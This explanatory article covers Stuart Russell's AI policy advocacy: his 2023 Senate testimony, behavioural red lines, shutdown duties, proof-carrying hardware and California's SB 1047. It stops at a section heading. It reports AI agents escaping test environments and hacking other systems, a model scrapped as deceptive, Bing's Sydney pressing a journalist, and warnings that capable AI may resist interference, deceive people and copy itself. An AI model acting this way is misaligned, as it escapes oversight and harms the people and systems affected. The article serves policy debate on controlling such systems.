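# Stuart Russell's policy advocacy: Senate testimony, SB 1047 and IASEAI

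## What did Russell ask the US Senate for in July 2023?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of binding law on advanced artificial intelligence. He earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined Berkeley, where he helped found the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI systems under human control. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, and explained his worries about AI to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He has testified to the US Senate, supported SB 1047 (a California bill on the most capable AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024), and advised people drafting the European Union's AI Act. He is also president of the International Association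 for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit.

On 25 July 2023 Russell set out what he wants from a national government in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), and said he wanted the hearing to help senators write enforceable laws.

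### From King Midas to the problem of control

Russell's case starts with a definition of intelligence. Russell (2023) explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that AI researchers borrowed from philosophy and economics the idea that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives, such as checkmate or a destination in a navigation app. He calls this the standard model, and it works as long as people state the objective correctly. When they don't, they have what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then saw his food and family turn to gold too. A capable machine with the wrong objective may block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people, because each of these helps it achieve the objective.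 He thinks better drafting won't solve this, because nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what they all are (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020).

Russell's everyday example of a misspecified objective is social media. He told the senators that companies trained recommender algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. In writing, he more carefully based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, which suggest that an algorithm can get more clicks by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to predict. He conceded that secrecy at the companies had ruled out the large experiments that would test this, and told Senator Amy Klobuchar that one platform had negotiated with his group for three years and then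 backed out. The example therefore illustrates how a misspecified objective could do harm on a huge scale, but doesn't establish that maximising clicks has done so.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, such as selling something, winning office or getting someone to marry them. Russell argued that a model that learns to imitate this writing may also pick up the goals, much as a multilingual model picks up separate languages from mixed text, and that something in a conversation may then activate one of them. He pointed to "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. One conversation can't show whether Sydney had a goal or was only continuing a love scene, and Russell wrote only that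 models "may be" forming objectives. He was firmer that nobody could check, because engineers can look at every one of a model's billions of parameters and still not know what goals, if any, it is pursuing.

For a decade, Russell's research had focused on how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are, which he calls the problem of control. The problem doesn't depend on machines being conscious, since a chess program beats a human player by being better at chess. Machines don't need bodies either, because AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis, and hire people to do the rest. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens.

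He has since become blunter about one popular answer, alignment. Russell spoke to The Information in early October 2026 for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported the interview at more length. Russell said that perfect alignment, meaning machines that know exactly what people want and help them get it, is out of reach. He also said he regrets the term, which he says he first used in 2014.

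That is slightly at odds with his 2023 testimony, which predicted that researchers would one day build "provably safe and beneficial" AI. The two positions are compatible if safety doesn't require a complete statement of human wishes, and his research has long assumed that it doesn't. Quanta Magazine reported that he wants machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences and which keep learning what those are. Even so, a company that has to prove its system safe faces a harder task if nobody can ever finish aligning it.

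### Who has to prove what

Russell wrote that providers of nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and food must all show, before sale, that their products meet stated safety criteria. "If that's not possible," he wrote, "so be it." Food-safety experts had assured him that sandwiches are subject to far more regulations than AI systems. In October 2026 he was still comparing AI with other regulated products, this time passenger aircraft, which may not fly without long testing and a certificate. According to InternetUA, he wanted compulsory state certification of models rather than the slower pace of development that Anthropic's leaders had proposed.

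Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to them. Nobody could write a positive template either, like the kind that exists for standard nuclear reactors. Developers had methods for correcting a model after its main training, such as having people rank its answers, but he thought these so porous that, if they were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He told the senators that reactor designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to a million years and then ten million, while the comparable science for AI was in its infancy.

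The weakest part of Russell's case is that no test exists for the gravest danger, so a duty to prove safety, taken literally, would keep every advanced system off the market. Russell instead asked the senators for a list of basic requirements that every system must satisfy, and said that a system could meet them all and still do harm. Amodei worried at the same hearing that without better ways to measure danger, regulation would become a rubber stamp. Aircraft certifiers know many of the ways aircraft crash, but in 2023 the comparison with them described what Russell hoped an AI regulator would become, not one that Congress could have set up that autumn.

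### The five headings

Russell grouped his requests under five headings: urgent regulation of current problems, basic safety requirements, a new agency, international coordination and safety research.

Russell put licensing first among the urgent measures, as a prerequisite for everything else. Providers would need official permission to operate. They would also register hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs, the long computations that produce a model, so that the government would at least know what existed. He compared the burden to that on restaurants, which need about ten kinds of permit to open and must train every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open in the United States every year. The comparison is a good enough reply to the fear that permits choke off new businesses. It is less helpful on whether an AI licence would protect anyone, because health inspectors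 know what to look for in a kitchen, and it is less clear what an AI inspector would look for.

He listed five other measures under the same heading: access for researchers to data from systems that could manipulate large numbers of people, precise definitions of fairness for algorithms, labels on machine-generated content, an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. When Klobuchar pressed him on faked videos of politicians, he suggested putting a big red frame around any machine-generated image and made clear that he did not want a "Ministry of Truth".

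Under the basic safety requirements, providers would have to withdraw any system that behaved unacceptably, for instance by copying itself or breaking into other computers. They would also have to build in a working way to shut their systems down.

For the agency he gave four reasons:

- It would bring AI expertise into the federal government.
- It could write rules itself, which matters when the technology changes faster than Congress legislates. The EU had already had to add an entire section to its draft AI Act for language models, which legislators did not have in view when drafting began.
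- The United States would find it hard to take part in global coordination with responsibility split among many agencies and committees.
- If AI grows into a large part of the economy, Congress will have to create such a body sooner or later.

When Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately, Russell asked first for the agency, then for systems that behave unacceptably to be taken off the market. Bengio also wanted a single agency. Amodei said he had no preference between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, as long as testing rules came quickly.

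Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. He agreed with her that existing law was insufficient and thought enforcement was too. He estimated, without giving a source, that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year by making automated calls to people on the Do Not Call list.

Russell complained that the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD and others were working on AI with little coordination and no clear mandate for an agreement that included every major power. He wanted a coordinating body but left open whether to model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on the agencies for civil aviation and shipping. He argued that states should be able to agree, as they had on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because they all have an interest in keeping AI safe and under human control. But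 states also have an interest in getting ahead of one another, and he said little about how an agreement would deal with that. When Blumenthal asked about rivals, Russell, who had been in China a month before, said Americans had slightly overstated the threat from Chinese laboratories. He said they were mostly building copies of American systems, though China definitely intended to lead.

Russell told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into startups pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. That was about ten times the funding of the National Science Foundation, which has to cover most American basic science. His written testimony gave a lower figure, citing the investor Ian Hogarth's count of $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023, or a little under $7 billion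 a month. No public agency could match either figure. Russell asked for more public funding for safety research and raised the idea of an international research organisation modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, but he put more faith in product recalls. A company that may have to withdraw its product until it can show that a fault will never recur has a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding the product.

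### Incumbents and capture

A familiar objection to licensing is that it protects existing companies. Large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions in revenue, unlike startups or university laboratories. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency that May, which did little to ease this suspicion. Hawley raised a related worry at the July hearing, though he did not attack licensing. He described AI in the hands of two or three corporations, "basically governments unto themselves", as the true nightmare, and he questioned Amodei at length about Google's stake in Anthropic.

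The restaurant figures only partly answer the objection, because restaurants don't have to prove anything that their industry is still working out how to prove. Russell also told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", since an AI system that harms people is not good AI. But a small developer with a harmless system would still have to go through the same process. A better reply is to ask less of small developers. Amodei drew a similar line at the hearing for openly released models, where he saw serious danger only in the larger ones. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, scaled its duties to the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Russell proposed no threshold in 2023, so the objection applies more strongly to his proposal than to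 that bill. He may have seen some merit in the objection. In a passage on having hardware check software before running it, he commended one design because it would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

Blumenthal warned that agencies often become captive to the industries they are supposed to regulate. His remedy was a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for the agency to act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the witnesses nodded. Judging by Russell's numbers, capture could happen even without bad faith, because an agency that the industry outspends many times over will depend on the industry for its evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the provider helps only if someone at the agency is able to evaluate the proof.

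A draft federal bill that *Politico* published in October 2026 bears on both objections. Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but the draft itself is good evidence that companies try to write their own rules. It is poor evidence that they want heavy licensing to keep rivals out, since Hashim reads it as a push for lighter rules.

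### What has dated

Some of the technical claims are now out of date. Russell wrote that language models still could not do multi-digit addition correctly or deliberate for long before answering, because each input passed through a fixed number of layers. As of December 2026, leading models add long numbers easily, do research-level mathematics and reason at length before they reply. Russell also thought that planning and managing activity over long periods would require a conceptual breakthrough. At the hearing, Amodei said that AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn chatbots into agents that act on the internet, was not particularly effective. Three years later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

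His forecast that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to produce AGI is harder to judge. Since 2023, developers have combined scale with new training methods and with tools that models can use, so nobody has quite tested scale alone. Still, progress has been much faster than a senator would have expected from his list of missing pieces.

Russell's doubts about language models do not undermine his policy argument, and mostly strengthen it. He described these doubts to the senators but warned against relying on them. He reminded the senators that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell concluded that it was better to prepare now and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. His case does depend on the claims that developers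 cannot read a system's goals and that nobody can state a sufficient test of safety. If researchers solved both problems, a regulator could set a standard for companies to meet, and a list of forbidden behaviours would matter much less.

### Congress since the hearing

In September 2023, about six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses. The framework is close to what Russell had asked for, but it is just as close to Blumenthal's own opening statement on 25 July. Before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal said that he had come to favour a regulatory agency and listed licensing among the points of growing consensus. Bengio also asked for licences. There is no evidence that Russell changed either senator's mind,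 and Congress did not enact the framework.

In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing for a vote, now on a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender reported resistance from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal introduced in July 2026, clearly resembles the shutdown duty in Russell's testimony. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill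 Switch*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Condition for releasing a model | Who tests |
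|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Official approval beforehand | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Compliance with government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

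Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service recorded on 3 December, is closest to Russell's licensing proposal, although it would license models and he spoke of licensing providers. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so requiring prior approval is a smaller change now than it was in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act is furthest from his principle because it has no binding standards, which leaves a company with nothing definite to prove.

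The SAFE AI Act includes the standards. Maloy described its purpose in terms Russell could have used: companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The release also announces civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The draft goes beyond Russell's 2023 requests by letting the government require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. It also gives the government's own evaluators some of the work of proof that Russell wanted providers to do. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

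## What are behavioural red lines, and could they be enforced?

Two of the duties that Russell proposed to the Senate, withdrawing a system that misbehaves and being able to shut it down, require someone to decide what counts as misbehaviour. To settle this, he suggests a list of behavioural red lines, which are things an AI system must never do, whoever asks for them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023, he conceded that "safe" was too general and ill-defined a requirement. Regulators could at least demand proof that a system won't do certain obviously unacceptable things.

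### From unacceptable behaviours to red lines

In July 2023 Russell wrote of "unacceptable behaviors", not yet of red lines, and named self-replication, breaking into other computers, guidance on biological and chemical weapons, and defamation of real people. Some of this had already happened. In an experiment with students at MIT, chatbots took an hour to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to obtain them. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction against an Australian mayor. The companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House that month had also listed unacceptable behaviours, but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

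Russell was speaking of red lines within weeks. He told an audience that September that the approach "puts the existential risk on the company", according to Fortune (2023), meaning that a firm that crossed a line would risk its own survival. He complained that the United States and Britain had no red lines, whereas China had already introduced rules for generative AI. In October he, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants asked governments to define red lines and to require the immediate termination of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

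The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that later campaigns cite. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that Russell signed it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its readiness to do these things. To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard.

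### The World Economic Forum paper

Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council set out the idea in more detail in *AI red lines*, a short paper the Forum published in March 2025. A use red line forbids people to use AI for some purpose, as the EU does with certain kinds of video surveillance. A behavioural red line constrains the system itself. For example, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, must not spy on people through webcams even when spying would help with a legitimate request. States mostly enforce rules on people by punishing them afterwards, but with a machine they can also set design requirements before anyone switches it on.

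A good red line, in the paper's terms, has three properties:

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: crossing the line does severe harm and plainly offends social norms.
- Universality: the line applies in every context, country and period.

The authors also want compliance to be difficult. If a company could comply by adding a filter to the system's output, it would learn nothing about building safer systems. So they prefer red lines that force companies to rigorously test and monitor the whole system. This aim can conflict with the aim of preventing the prohibited behaviour, because a regulator who only wanted to stop AI systems from hacking would accept a cheap filter that worked.

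The paper gives nine examples, and the authors stress that they do not necessarily advocate putting any of them into law. The table sets them beside the two earlier lists.

| Behaviour | Russell's testimony, July 2023 | Beijing statement, March 2024 | Forum paper, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Yes | Yes, and improving itself | Yes |
| Breaking into computers | Yes | Only attacks that do serious damage | Yes |
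| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes |
| Defaming real people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revealing private or secret information | Proprietary or secret training data | No | Private information |
| Physically attacking people | A ban on algorithms that decide to kill | No | Yes, with a possible military exception |
| Posing as a human | A right to know that one is dealing with a machine | No | Yes |
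| Unauthorised surveillance | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Only a call for precise definitions of fairness | No | Yes |
| Seeking power | No | Yes | No |
| Misleading designers or regulators | No | Yes | No |

### One line, from definition to recall

"No breaking into computer systems" does well on all three properties. The test is whether the system had authorisation, and a computer's owner can usually say whether they gave it. Some cases are awkward, such as when a bank uses an AI agent to attack its own network to find weaknesses, or when an agent finds a password that somebody carelessly left on a public web page. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 explainer on the OECD's AI website, recommends drawing one boundary around what is definitely acceptable and another around what is definitely not, then using case studies to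 narrow the grey area between them. The bank's test is acceptable, but the password case would start in the grey area and a regulator would have to rule on it.

Before releasing a system, the provider might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For an agent that processes invoices, the provider might argue that the agent has login details for only two systems, that the network blocks connections to anything else, and that skilled testers tried for weeks to persuade it to carry out an attack and failed. The World Economic Forum paper calls formal proof the gold standard but allows other kinds of evidence. A safety case covers one setting, so the provider would need a new one before giving the same agent unrestricted internet access.

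Once the agent was in use, automated tools backed by human auditors would watch for attempted break-ins, and a violation would trigger a shutdown. Russell's termination obligation covers this shutdown. He took it from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, drew up in 2018. It requires providers to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to stop the system, any copies of it and any other active programs it has created, and to use it when specified conditions occur.

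Red lines are hard to enforce on downloaded copies of a model, because the provider can't switch them off as it can its own servers. Russell proposed in December 2023 that every copy of an open model should register itself and carry code that lets the regulator terminate it. In the same statement he said that users find it "trivially easy" to strip the safety training out of open models. Someone who can do that may well be able to delete the termination code too.

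Involuntary recall, the last of these, is the compulsory withdrawal of a system until its provider shows that the fault will never recur. Russell told the senators that a company which didn't understand its system well enough to show this would have to redesign it or risk going out of business. He added that recall requires companies to report incidents, which they had no duty to do in 2023. According to the hearing transcript on GovInfo, Amodei also wanted a recall mechanism, because tests would sometimes pass a system that later turned out to be dangerous. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered how many consumers had ignored recalls and said there had to be "teeth". Ignored recalls are less of a problem for a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers, since the provider can withdraw it from everybody at once, but they are a bigger problem for downloaded models than for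 cars.

Other red lines are harder to define. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what they intend and what they already know. A page about growing bacteria could help a student with homework or supply the step someone needs to make a weapon. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. Russell and his co-authors concede all of this. The Beijing line against seeking power is at least as hard to define, because an agent that acquires more computing capacity to finish a harmless task has, in a sense, increased its power.

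### The agents that got out

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted that December. Breaking into other computers was one of the first behaviours Russell told the Senate to forbid, so the incidents are a fair test of his idea of red lines.

The incidents support Russell's choice of line. They also count against any safety case that relies mainly on containment, since containment failed. And they expose a gap in the recall proposal, because a regulator can't withdraw a system from the market while the company is still testing it, and a system under test can evidently do damage outside the company. The signatories of the first IDAIS statement had allowed for this, since they wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release.

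The incidents pose another problem for Russell. If two leading companies couldn't keep their agents from crossing a fairly clear line during their own tests, they could hardly prove that the agents would never cross it in use.

### Can anyone prove that a system will never do something?

Behavioural red lines probably couldn't be enforced for the large neural networks that companies now sell. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes this, though it was written in support of red lines. Developers can't trace why a model produces a given output. If they could, they would probably find that the model does cross the lines, because it has learned to imitate people, who cross them too. Ordinary testing can't establish that a model will comply either, since attackers search deliberately for the one prompt that defeats the safeguards. Russell's research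 group had found a hidden weakness of this kind in Go programs. Programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style.

Russell anticipated the complaint that preventing these behaviours is too hard. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. Nuclear regulators set limits on accidents whether or not an operator knows how to build a plant that meets them. On this view, regulators should base the standard on how much protection people need and should not lower it because the industry can't meet it.

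That is a good answer to companies that say the requirement is too difficult, but it leaves open what a regulator should do on the first day of enforcement. A regulator that insisted on mathematical proof would have to remove every large language model from the market, including those that have made only minor errors. Russell asked for "proofs" in December 2023, but three months later he signed the Beijing statement, which also accepts rigorous empirical evaluations and quantitative guarantees. The forum paper uses the phrase "high-confidence guarantees". A regulator would need to know how much confidence is enough, and Russell has not given a number.

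The number matters most for defamation. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day and defamed somebody in one of every ten million answers would cross the line a hundred times a day. Russell wanted immediate withdrawal for "anything from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons", and on a strict reading that would take every chatbot off the market. Courts normally deal with libel through damages and corrections, and those remedies, or the fines that Russell suggested as an extra, would suit chatbots better than recall, even though a newspaper that libelled a hundred people a day would not last long. Recall makes more sense for irreversible harm, so the Beijing signatories' list is stronger for leaving defamation out.

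### Computers that refuse unsafe software

None of these rules would stop a criminal who ignores them. Russell thinks policing the spread of software is "essentially impossible", so he looked to hardware. Today's computers, which he calls type-A machines, run any program unless they detect that it is malicious. He wants to replace them with type-B machines, which would run a program only after checking that it is safe. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so someone who wanted to evade the check could not easily make their own chips.

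At first the computer might only check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Russell's preferred version is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated safety rule, and the computer checks the proof against the program before running it. Checking a proof can be quick even if finding it takes enormous effort, and the computer doesn't have to trust the developer.

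Russell admits that the change would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He suggests that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type-B machines. But people would keep using the old computers for years.

A more basic difficulty is that a proof needs an exact rule. Such rules are available for some properties of conventional software, such as never accessing another program's memory. But a language model consists mostly of a huge file of numbers, which a fairly ordinary program multiplies together. A computer could verify that program perfectly without establishing whether the numbers will produce a poem or a plan for a cyberattack. Signatures are practical now, but they identify the producer without showing that the product is safe. Somebody would also have to decide who may sign, which brings back the licensing authority that Russell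 hoped to avoid. Proof-carrying code for advanced AI is still a research programme, and Congress could not usefully mandate it yet.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They urged governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Russell signed, and his Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the campaign with two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. He said that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that the major powers had to "ensure it is not the last".

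The signatories did not say which red lines they wanted, and Gizmodo mocked them for it in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The organisers argue that scientists and diplomats have to negotiate the definitions. The vague text probably helped attract employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it also postponed the hardest work, which is agreeing on the lines. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), participants at a meeting the organisers held later discussed seven areas for red lines, from manipulation to autonomous weapons, but did not fully agree on specific lines.

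A month after the launch, Russell signed a blunter document, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

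Russell played down the word "prohibition". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the same text an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell's reading fits the safety condition, which is his usual rule that the developer must prove its system safe. But the text also requires public support, so even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would have to wait, which is closer to a ban than he allowed.

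### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. The campaign's timetable was more modest than its headline demand. In *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the organisers said they hoped that either the UN General Assembly or a group of willing states would open treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

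UN officials have taken up the cause. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His target is almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and he is about to leave office.

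Many governments fear that a rival would ignore the red lines and pull ahead. The campaign's organisers point out that states negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. A model on a server would be harder for inspectors to spot than a chemical stockpile, and its owner could copy it in minutes. Closing markets, as the Beijing signatories threatened, would hurt a country that sells AI abroad but would do little to restrain a military laboratory.

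Americans usually have China in mind when they raise this objection. Yet Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Such statements are easy to make, and nobody has tested China's sincerity by offering it a treaty. The open refusal has come from the United States. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he meant to encourage AI, "not rein it in", and dismissed international control of it as a "globalist scheme" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

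States have made the most progress on red lines for weapons. Russell wanted the ban on algorithms that can decide to kill to cover civilian devices too, such as a door camera with a gun attached. He wrote that the simplest rule would bar computers from controlling any device designed to inflict physical harm. That rule is fairly clear, but it would cover much existing military equipment. Blumenthal remarked at the hearing that new military aircraft "basically fly on computers". The forum paper that Russell co-wrote in 2025 is less strict and would allow regulated military uses.

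In a footnote to his testimony, Russell accepted that a general ban on lethal autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, and suggested starting with a ban on AI in the nuclear launch chain. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons more broadly, as *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted making it so.

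## Why did Russell back California's SB 1047, and what became of it?

Russell backed SB 1047 as the minimum a government should do about advanced AI, while Congress was passing no AI legislation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It included a shutdown requirement much like the one Russell had described to the US Senate, but it left out licensing, which had been his first request.

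### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 a RAND Corporation researcher told TIME that no existing system was large enough to qualify.

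The legislature wanted to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

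A developer's duties ran through the life of a model:

- **Before training**, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
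- **Every year**, it had to have an independent audit, starting in 2026, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It also had 72 hours to report any safety incident.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue over violations. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations, but only if a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages or order a company to stop, which was the closest the bill came to the involuntary recall Russell proposed. The bill protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state, even if their employer had broken no law. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's rules on audits and on the computing threshold, but not the models themselves.

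Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Legislators dropped the division and left oversight to the board, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. A careful developer whose model turned out to be dangerous could meet the new standard but might not have met the original one, so the original wording was closer to Russell's view that companies should have to prove safety.

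### The letter of 7 August 2024

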